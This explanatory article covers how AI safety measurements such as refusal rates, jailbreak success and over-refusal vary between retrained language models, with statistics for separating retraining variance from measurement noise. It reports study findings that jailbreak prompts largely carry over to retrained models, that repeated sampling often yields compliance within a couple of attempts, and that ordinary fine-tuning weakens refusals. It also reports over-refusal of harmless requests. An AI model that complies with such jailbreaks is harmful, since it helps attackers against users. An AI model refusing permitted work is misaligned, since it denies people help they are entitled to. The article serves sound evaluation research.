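# How much AI safety results vary between training runs, and what stability theory says about it

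## Does a safety result describe one model or the method that trained it?

Researchers report many findings about language model safety as scores, such as the share of harmful requests a model declines, the share of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that succeed, or the accuracy of a deception detector. They usually compute each score on a single trained model. But training involves chance, so a second model trained by the same procedure can score differently. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied this variation for decades. A related branch of learning theory, the study of algorithmic stability, covers how much a trained model changes when its training data changes slightly.

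In a typical case, a research group devises a new way to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. The group trains one model, sends it 500 harmful requests, counts 460 refusals, and reports that its method yields safe models, with a refusal rate of 92%. The count is evidence about that model, but the group has drawn a conclusion about the method after using it to train only one model.

Published studies often train only one model per experimental condition, largely because training is expensive. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra training on documents about intended values changes how models of up to 110 billion parameters behave. Because of the expense, they used one seed per condition in most places, which they list as a limitation, and some of their error bars come from evaluating a single trained model. Relying on one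 seed was already common before chatbots. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites a survey of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed random seed.

### Model score and method score

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the difference with two products. A company that makes an instrument for sorting blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into the instrument, so the company needs to know the accuracy of that classifier. An e-mail program's junk filter learns from the messages each user flags, so each user ends up with a different filter. The company that sells the program has to choose a learning algorithm, and it needs to know how well the algorithm does across training sets that nobody has seen yet.

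*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) calls the two questions EvaluateModel and EvaluateAlg. It points out that a paper may state that "Logistic regression performs well on this problem" but support this with the held-out accuracy of one fitted model. The 92% claim has the same form. Confusing the two questions matters because, as Luo and Barber prove, limited data can make EvaluateAlg impossible to answer even when EvaluateModel is easy.

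To distinguish a model from the method that trained it, we can treat the method as a function that takes a training set S and a seed ξ (the Greek letter xi) and returns a model. The training set contains n examples, and the seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a training run. Let g(S, ξ) be the safety score that this model would get if evaluators could measure it without error, over every request of the relevant kind and with unlimited sampled answers.

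| Quantity | Definition | What the average runs over |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | g(S, ξ) | Nothing: one training set, one seed |
| Fixed-data method score | Average of g(S, ξ) over ξ, with S held fixed | Seeds |
| Method score | Average of g(S, ξ) over ξ and over fresh training sets S of size n | Seeds and data |

If the table measured prediction error instead of safety, the top row would be what Luo and Barber call model risk, and the bottom row would be what they call algorithm risk. Researchers estimate the middle row when they rerun their code with new seeds. They can't tell from extra seeds whether their one training set was unusually favorable. The method score also applies only to a particular n and source of data. For example, a method that works well with 10,000 safety examples may do worse with 1,000.

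These quantities can differ widely. Suppose a group records 460 refusals out of 500, a score of 92%. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or 1.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 89.6% to 94.4%. The group then trains five more models on the same data with new seeds, and they score 83, 85, 87, 88 and 96%, all outside the interval. The six scores average 88.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, about four times the reported standard error.

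The interval is calculated correctly, but it covers only the uncertainty from using 500 requests. It leaves out variation between models, because one model answered all of them. With 50,000 requests, the interval would shrink to about a quarter of a point either side of 92%, and the other five models' rates would fall further outside it. Comparisons between methods have the same problem. A standard test on 500 requests per model would find a significant difference between a model that refuses 92% and one that refuses 88%, yet here both came from the same method. If they had come from two methods, the group might have credited the better one with a four-point gain. A spread of about this size is plausible. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) puts the standard error of judging a pretraining data recipe by one model at 3.44 points.

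### What changes from one run to the next

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a network whose weights (its adjustable numbers) start out random learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training teaches it to do both. Chang and colleagues, for instance, first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. They then used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

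Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data. Post-training is largely fine-tuning, and users also fine-tune finished models for their own purposes. Their fine-tuning can weaken refusals, by an amount that varies between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one small model reached a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

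A refusal benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests with a rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT are public examples. XSTest instead checks whether models refuse harmless requests. Because a model's answers vary, evaluators may sample several for each request, and they often use another language model to label them.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The probe is usually a weighted sum of those numbers with a threshold, and researchers train it to tell one kind of text from another, such as deceptive from honest statements. They often report its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

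Two runs of one method can differ in their initial weights and in the order of the data. Each training step adjusts the weights from the previous step, so a new order leads to a different endpoint. A new random seed can also change the contents of the training sequences. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used training software that shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (word fragments), so every seed produced its own set of sequences.

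The data sample can also differ. A group that collects new safety examples, from new annotators or new prompts, gets a different S. Dietterich warned that adding or deleting even a few examples may change a classifier greatly. The statistician Leo Breiman called this instability.

Hardware can also make training runs differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed?*, a paper on image generators, lists other causes, including software that selects its algorithms automatically. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical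 runs diverge, and that the effect faded quickly as training went on. So S and ξ do not strictly determine the model. The simplest remedy is to count the hardware's rounding as part of ξ.

"We used three seeds" is an incomplete description unless it says which stage of training was repeated. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, a pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, while a post-training seed sets only the order of the examples. Researchers who repeat only post-training keep the base model fixed, so their average describes the method as applied to that one base model.

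### Underspecification

The distinction between a model and its training method matters because the same method can produce models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. As a simple analogy, a pipeline that selects only for x + y = 10 can return any of infinitely many solutions, which have different values of x − y.

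Baines and colleagues built such a case on purpose. Their models learned to assign crews to trading voyages from 8,192 examples in which the most profitable choice was also the one that a written charter prescribed, so both rules fitted the examples equally well. On new cases where the rules disagreed, a model first trained on documents about charter-following clerks followed the charter 90% of the time, while one first trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks maximised profit 92% of the time. The earlier documents determined which rule each model mostly followed, but when nothing in the training method favours either rule, the random seed can determine it instead.

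D'Amour and colleagues showed that the random seed alone can change how well an image classifier handles unfamiliar images. They trained 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the clean photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The wider spread suggests that the seed affected what each copy learned, because if the training photographs had led every copy to the same bad shortcut, all 50 would have failed to about the same degree.

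They found the same pattern in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models. All of them worked out what a pronoun refers to with an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. They concluded that results on such stress tests are "statements about individual model checkpoints, and not about architectures or learning algorithms" (a checkpoint is one saved set of weights). Jailbreak benchmarks resemble stress tests because attackers look for prompts unlike those in the safety training.

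Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times on the same corpus with different initial weights and data orders. They distinguish the artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. On a test of gender bias in pronoun resolution, accuracy was 62.6% ± 1.2% across runs, but the correlation that measures bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have correctly reported almost no bias or a great deal, depending on the model.

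The average over runs still supported a claim about the method. Further training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped lowered the mean correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and most individual runs improved. These means estimate fixed-data method scores because the runs in each group shared a corpus.

PolyPythias reports less variation between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues trained or collected 10 runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent among runs of the same size. However, in two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, the training loss spiked and accuracy ended more than two standard deviations from the mean on at least one test.

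Models trained with different seeds also disagreed on individual questions, even though their accuracy was similar. Agreement between their answers settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues found milder disagreement in fine-tuning. Five copies of one model all scored close to 85% on a set of yes-or-no questions, but two copies gave different answers to about one question in twenty. Gender bias scores varied widely across the PolyPythias runs, though van der Wal and colleagues suspect this reflects small and unreliable benchmarks more than real differences between the models. The PolyPythias models are base models that were not trained to refuse, so their steady scores on general tests are weak evidence about refusal rates.

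How much a result varies between training runs probably depends on how firmly the training data determines the behaviour being measured. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters, reports helpfulness scores of 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for three seeds of one recipe. The last fourteen checkpoints, across all recipes, ranged from 75 to 82, only slightly wider than the spread from seeds alone. Adding a class of examples that the data had lacked raised refusals of one kind of request from 34 to 64 out of 64 on new phrasings, and they stayed there across seeds. This is one very small model, but the result fits the account of underspecification, because the added examples settled a behaviour that the data had left to the seed.

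### Who needs which answer

A developer about to release a model needs its model score, because people will use only that model, not the others the same method might have produced. For requests like the 500 in the example, the interval from 89.6% to 94.4% properly estimates that score, and retraining would not improve the estimate. If the developer later trains a replacement, even with the same code and data, the replacement needs its own test.

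Researchers who recommend a method make a claim about models that other people will train. Readers who will reuse the published training set need the fixed-data method score, while those who will collect their own data need the method score. Many readers will also want the retraining variance, which is the variance of the model score across runs. A team that can do only one training run may reasonably prefer a method that averages 90% refusal with a standard deviation of one point to one that averages 92% with a standard deviation of six.

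The largest models get one full training run each, so averaging a safety result over runs nobody will make has no practical use in deciding whether to release a model. But developers also publish their methods, compare them with rivals' methods and apply them to the next model. When they do, they rely on a future run giving much the same result.

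## How is variation from retraining separated from noise in the measurement?

If a group trains five models with the same method and gets five different refusal rates, part of the spread reflects real differences between the models and part is measurement noise. The group can estimate each part by measuring every model several times. The standard framework is generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing. It uses analysis of variance to split measurement error into components such as raters, test items and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to essay grading.

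Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derived a similar breakdown for one language model whose answers other language models grade. Adding training runs to their formula gives the variance of an average score over R runs, n prompts, m sampled responses per prompt and K judges:

σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/n + σ²(run × prompt)/(Rn) + σ²(response)/(Rnm) + σ²(residual)/(RnmK) + σ²(judge)/K

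| Component | Source of the variation | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Some trained models refuse more than others | More runs |
| Prompt | Some requests are harder to refuse than others | More prompts |
| Run × prompt | Each model has its own weak spots | More prompts or runs |
| Response | One model answers the same prompt differently each time | More responses, prompts or runs |
| Residual | A judge labels inconsistently | More of anything |
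| Judge | Some judges are stricter than others | More judges |

If all the models answer the same prompts and one judge labels every answer, an unusually hard set of prompts or a strict judge shifts all the scores together. That distorts the average refusal rate but adds little to the spread between runs.

### A worked example

Suppose the group trains five models and measures each one's refusal rate five times, using 200 fresh requests each time. The results, in percent, are as follows.

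| Run | Five measurements | Average | Variance within the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 80, 84, 82, 84 | 83 | 4 |
| 2 | 84, 90, 88, 85, 88 | 87 | 6 |
| 3 | 91, 90, 88, 93, 88 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 88, 91, 86, 88, 92 | 89 | 6 |
| 5 | 91, 89, 94, 92, 89 | 91 | 4.5 |

The variances within runs average 5, which estimates the measurement noise. The five run averages have a mean of 88 and a variance of (25 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 9)/4 = 10. But each run average also contains noise, with a variance of 5/5 = 1. Subtracting this leaves a retraining variance of 10 − 1 = 9, or a standard deviation of 3 points. When runs barely differ, the subtraction can give a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero.

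A single measurement of a single model therefore has a variance of 9 + 5 = 14 as an estimate of the method's average. Measuring one model 25 times would have given a variance of 9 + 5/25 = 9.2, and more requests could not have brought it below 9. The five-by-five design reduces the variance to 9/5 + 5/25 = 2. The standard deviation of 3 points is a rough estimate because it is based on five runs. If model scores follow a bell curve, its 95% interval is about 1.6 to 9 points.

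Because the group sent fresh requests each time, the repeats also captured noise from the choice of requests. If it had sent the same 200 requests every time, the repeats would have shown only the noise from sampling and judging responses, and a model that happened to do well on those requests would have been mistaken for a safer one.

### Noise without any retraining

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much refusals vary when the model stays the same. A language model normally picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.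 Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got more than one label across their 20 responses.

Larsen retrained no models, and the seeds controlled only the choice of words. The label changes are therefore measurement noise and can't be used to predict what a new training run would do. Some of them also come from deliberate changes in temperature. At a fixed temperature of 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts changed label across the five seeds.

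These percentages overstate the effect on a benchmark's average. Suppose a quarter of the 876 prompts were coin tosses and the model always gave the same decision on the rest. With one response per prompt, the refusal rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.25/876), or 0.8 points, because most of the changes would cancel out. The changes matter more to an attacker, who can ask again. Among the prompts that a model fully complied with at least once, the median expected number of attempts before it complied was two.

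Even at temperature 0, between 5 and 12% of prompts changed label. Hardware rounding probably explains part of this, since one model, Qwen 2.5, gave identical text across all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts. The judge also contributed, giving mixed labels on nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5's five replies were identical.

More responses will average out that sort of inconsistency, but not a judge's general strictness. Zhu and colleagues had five language models grade one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions scored from 1 to 10. With one response per question and one judge, their estimates for GPT-5.2 imply a variance of 0.016 from questions, responses and residual noise together, and 0.339 from the choice of judge. Doubling the number of questions would halve the first figure and leave the second unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports the same problem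 in essay scoring, where each judge agreed closely with itself but erred in its own direction.

Safety classifiers disagree in the same way. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on the output of one image generator, and the share of images flagged as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, depending on the classifier. All four showed much the same pattern across generators trained on different data, though. So a single judge can be adequate for comparing models but still give a poor estimate of how often any of them fails.

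### The effect of a finite test set

Even with perfect judging and no randomness in the answers, equally good models can score differently on a limited test set. Jordan argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) that this accounts for most of the apparent variation between runs in standard image classification. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

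To find out whether the highest-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points. Nearly all of their advantage had come from the particular images in the first half.

Jordan's explanation is that each run gets a different selection of borderline images right, almost as if it tossed a separate weighted coin for each image. Independent tosses would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 observed. Jordan proved that subtracting the variance due to these tosses, with a slight rescaling, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy. As in the five-by-five example, the subtraction removes the noise, and it leaves a standard deviation of 0.033 points, which means about 95% of the variance in test accuracy came from the finite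 test set.

Safety benchmarks often have far fewer than 10,000 items, so this effect is larger for them. If a method's average refusal rate is p and models differ only by independent chance on each of n prompts, the standard deviation between runs is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). The six models in the earlier example averaged 88.5% on 500 requests, so the maximum is 1.4 points, and a standard deviation of that size would not be evidence that the models differed. Their actual standard deviation was 4.8 points, and removing the maximum noise still leaves √(4.8² − 1.4²), or 4.6 points.

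Safety scores may be less stable than the accuracy of Jordan's classifiers, because Jordan found two cases where results varied more between runs, and both resemble safety testing. The first was unstable fine-tuning, and refusal training is largely fine-tuning. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times, the standard deviation of its true accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The second was test data unlike the training data, as jailbreaks often are. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

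### Estimates from repeated training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared training variation with sampling error. They first built several training corpora and interpreted the differences in accuracy, then retrained one configuration with new seeds. Its three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured from single runs.

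They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. The comparison is loose, because it compares the standard deviation between runs (4.4 points) with a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points, and the one between runs is about two and a half times as large. The training figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. They report a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

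The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so formatting failures may explain some of its lost accuracy. The test measured reasoning, not safety, but a similar problem could distort a refusal score if retraining changed how a model words its refusals and the judge missed the new wording.

Friedrich and colleagues repeated both training and measurement. They trained an image generator on about 8 million images, 1.2% of them unsafe, and again on the same collection without the unsafe images. They used five training seeds for each dataset, then generated 10,000 images from every model with each of five generation seeds. They attribute 6% of the variance in unsafe output to the training seed when the training data included the unsafe images, and 55% when it did not.

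Both shares are too high, because they include the noise that remains in each run's average. Subtracting that noise from the published measurements, as in the worked example, gives about 0% and 40%. The measurements also look unreliable. In both five-by-five tables, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers, which suggests a copying error. One model in the second condition has unsafe rates ranging from 11.4 to 19.6% across generation seeds, but with 10,000 images per rate, chance should produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.4 points. Friedrich and colleagues later retrained that condition with two of the original seeds. The original models had averaged 17.2 and 14.5%, but both new models scored 15.6%. The 55% figure is therefore weak evidence that the training seed matters much in this setting.

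The main comparison is better supported. The unsafe rate averaged 21.8% with unsafe training images and 17.7% without them. The reported 95% interval for the 17.7% average is 16.7 to 18.8%, but it was calculated as if 25 measurements of five models came from 25 separate models. An interval based on the five run averages is wider, at 15.2 to 20.2%, but still lies below 21.8%.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

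Noise makes averages from different runs look further apart and correlations look weaker. Suppose researchers want to know whether two models fail on the same prompts. They estimate each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt from a few responses, then correlate the two sets of rates. Even identical models would have a correlation below 1, because their sampled responses would differ.

In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed correcting the observed correlation between two sets of scores by dividing it by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two sets. Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences, so a value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance is real and 30% is measurement error (*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, 2026). Chang and colleagues used this correction in their study of 150 models.

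To estimate reliability, they split each model's responses into odd- and even-numbered ones, computed non-refusal rates from each half, and correlated the two. Since each half has only half the data, this correlation, h, understates the reliability of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts it to 2h/(1 + h). If h is 0.67 for both models, each has a reliability of 1.34/1.67, or 0.80. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.68 between the models by √(0.80 × 0.80) then gives 0.85, so just over half of the apparent disagreement would be noise.

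When reliability is low, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the corrected correlation, which can even exceed 1. The correction removes only noise that differs between the two halves. If a judge always mislabels a certain kind of reply, the mistake appears in both halves and counts as a real difference between prompts. When both models give that kind of reply to the same prompts, the judge's error makes them look more alike than they are.

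## How much do refusal rates and jailbreak results change between retrained models?

Retraining a language model with the same method can change its refusal rate by several percentage points. Repeating its pretraining also changes which jailbreaks work best against it. A training method's large effects tend to appear with any random seed, but researchers who train only one model per method often rank similar methods in the wrong order.

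### Repeating the fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested how reliably ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public collections of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 examples, with safety-related questions left out. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They sent every copy the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that a model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

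The widest gap between seeds, the 0.73 to 0.82 mentioned earlier, came from the Llama model after four passes through Dolly. The training seed probably does not account for all of it, because the tests appear to have been run at temperature 0.7, where a model's answers also vary by chance. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, this variation could give the score a standard deviation of up to √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or 2.0 points. The scores of five equally harmful models would then typically span up to 4.6 points. The nine-point gap is also the largest of 20 (two models, two datasets and five passes), so the seed usually has a smaller effect.

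Despite this variation, fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful with both datasets. Researchers who used only one of the five seeds would have found the same thing, whichever seed they used.

Conclusions about smaller effects are less reliable. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that testing only one model could have suggested the opposite. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether longer fine-tuning does more damage. Fraser and colleagues found that average harmfulness either rose or stayed level with more passes through the training data. They argue that claims that one safeguard works better than another should include an estimate of uncertainty, even if that means testing fewer models with more runs each.

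A result that holds for every seed can still depend on the model and the data. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's online service, perhaps because OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. Llama was much less harmful after they fine-tuned it on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions than after they fine-tuned it on the human-written answers.

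Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a wider range of tasks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. They varied the fine-tuning settings instead of the seed. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell. By the last pass, the two largest models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only the smallest was more harmful on average. So fine-tuning on harmless data does not always cause the damage that Fraser and colleagues saw with every seed.

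### Repeating the pretraining

In all these experiments, each set of repeated runs started from the same pretrained model. To find out what a new pretraining run changes, Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of base models trained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a set of text sources and the rules for filtering and mixing them. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens with different seeds.

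Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models. They sent each one 3,212 jailbreak prompts and sampled 20 responses per prompt, for about 9.6 million responses. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify safety behaviour, labelled each response as a refusal or not.

Each model therefore had a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. Chang and colleagues correlated these lists for every pair of models, using Spearman's correction for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean that the prompts one model refused more often were also the ones the other model refused more often.

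| What differs between the two models | Pairs | Correlation, all jailbreaks | Correlation, template and request effects removed | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 75 | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining seed, same data recipe | 300 | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. The size of the seed's effect surprised Chang and colleagues, who had preregistered a prediction that the data would matter at least as much. Even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed changed the pattern almost as much as a new seed did.

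Models from different pretraining runs still give fairly similar results, partly because some jailbreaks work on almost any model and some requests are easy to refuse. Chang and colleagues removed this shared part using 1,212 prompts, each of which put one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates (reusable jailbreak text that can surround any request). They estimated the average effect of each template and each request on each model, subtracted both, and correlated what was left between models. The correlation was 0.946 for models that shared a pretraining run, but 0.421 for those that shared only a data recipe. Models from different pretraining runs are therefore much less alike in which combinations of template and request work on them.

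Of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten, 60.9% were also that reliable against a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe (last column of the table). Most of the others became less reliable but didn't fail completely. Only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least nine times in ten on one model and at most one time in ten on another from the same recipe. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another run. An attacker's best prompts for one model would therefore work nearly as well on its retrained replacement.

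The differences are still consistent enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one post-trained model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. When they tried to identify the data recipe of a base model left out of the comparison, they succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts.

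### Why the average rate behaves differently

The data recipe has little effect on which jailbreaks work but a large effect on how often they work. Both can be true because a correlation ignores differences in overall level. If one model complies with three prompts 10, 40 and 70% of the time, and another complies with them 20, 50 and 80% of the time, the correlation between the models is 1, although their average non-refusal rates are 40% and 50%.

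Chang and colleagues calculated each model's average non-refusal rate over all the jailbreaks and split the variance across models into three parts. The data recipe accounted for 49%, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. The corresponding standard deviations are about 3.5, 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Sampling noise added only 0.15 points, because each average includes more than 64,000 responses.

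The order of the post-training examples therefore affects the average refusal rate, even though it hardly changes the pattern across prompts. It seems to raise or lower the rates on many prompts together. This makes the post-training seed a substantial source of error in estimates of how often a method's models refuse. Researchers could miss this error if they checked only the correlation of 0.984.

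The exact shares are uncertain because there were only 25 recipes, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. The shares also depend on the judge. When Chang and colleagues used a different safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share fell to 23%, while the base model accounted for 49% and the post-training seed for 28%. Under both judges, the base model and post-training seed, which vary within a recipe, together accounted for about half of the variance or more.

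### Rankings of data and attacks

One model gives a poor estimate of its recipe's average non-refusal rate, because the standard error is 3.44 points and the standard deviation between recipes is only 3.5 points. Training one model on each of two pretraining datasets and comparing their non-refusal rates is therefore an unreliable way for a developer to tell which dataset leads to a safer chatbot.

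Chang and colleagues checked how often this simple test would give the wrong answer. They compared each model from one recipe with each model from another, and treated the order of the two recipes' six-model averages as correct. The single models gave the opposite order in 23.4% of comparisons. The error rate was 45%, close to chance, for recipes less than one point apart, but only 0.6% for recipes at least eight points apart. These figures are probably slightly low, because each six-model average includes the model being checked.

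Rankings of attacks also change between retrained models. Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often look for the jailbreak template with the highest success rate. In the experiment, the most successful of the 91 templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

Losing first place can mean little if several templates are almost tied, so the size of the lead matters. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, a new post-training seed reversed their order in 2.2% of cases and a new pretraining seed in 25.3%. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases after a new pretraining run. The full ranking was more stable than first place, with a rank correlation of 0.741 between pretraining runs of the same recipe.

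A red team's list of successful attacks is therefore a reasonable starting point for testing a newly pretrained model, but a poor substitute for searching again. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, even when the data has not changed. A developer who has repeated only the post-training on the same data has less reason to search again, because the ranking of attacks changes much less.

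### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. In some experiments, this over-refusal varies more between training runs than refusal of harmful requests does.

Chang and colleagues also sent their 150 models 1,774 harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. The standard error from using one model per recipe was 4.51 points, compared with 3.44 on jailbreaks, and comparing single models put 28.3% of recipe pairs in the wrong order. Differences between base models of the same recipe accounted for 72% of the variance, and the recipe for 12%. Comparing pretraining datasets by over-refusal would therefore mostly measure differences between individual runs.

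Post-training alone can also change over-refusal. In a side experiment with another 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, Chang and colleagues repeated only the last stage, direct preference optimization, with three seeds. The models refused 37.3, 30.9 and 29.7% of the prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful. This was the widest range among the seven sources of prompts they tested. When they repeated the last stage with the same seed, the rate changed by only 0.6 percentage points.

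In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from a larger model. They trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to refuse requests for political propaganda while still answering factual questions about politics. They ran three versions of their method with two seeds each and compared the seeds after each pass through the data, for up to 12 passes. The largest gaps between seeds were as follows.

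| Measure | Desired behaviour | Largest gap between seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 250 harmless prompts | Answer | 8.0 |
| Harmless half of matched political pairs, 1,539 prompts | Answer | 6.5 |
| Main set of harmful political requests | Refuse | 4.1 |
| Harmful half of matched political pairs, 1,539 prompts | Refuse | 3.1 |
| Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks | Refuse or answer safely | 2.3 |

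The XSTest gap of 8.0 points is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it is the largest of 35 comparisons and, with 250 prompts, chance differences between two equally good models could have a standard deviation of more than 4 points. The matched pairs give a fairer comparison because both halves have the same number of prompts. Chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.8 points on either half, so the 6.5-point gap on the harmless half probably reflects a real difference between the models. López-Ávila and colleagues call the exercise a sensitivity check because two seeds are too few to estimate a variance.

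Some of their results are much larger than these gaps. Adding harmless political questions that closely resembled the harmful ones reduced over-refusal on the matched pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, a drop more than four times the largest gap between seeds on the same test. With the extra questions, the results for the two seeds were also nearly the same after the final pass, at about 2% over-refusal. This fits the account of underspecification, although rates close to zero also have less room to vary.

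Very small tests can't show whether retraining matters. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, reports refusal rates of 20% and 40% after an attack for two runs of the same configuration. The test used only ten prompts, so the runs differed by two responses. A measured refusal rate of 50% on ten prompts has a 95% interval from 24% to 76%. The paper lists a larger test set and averaging over seeds as the first changes to make.

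### How far the findings extend

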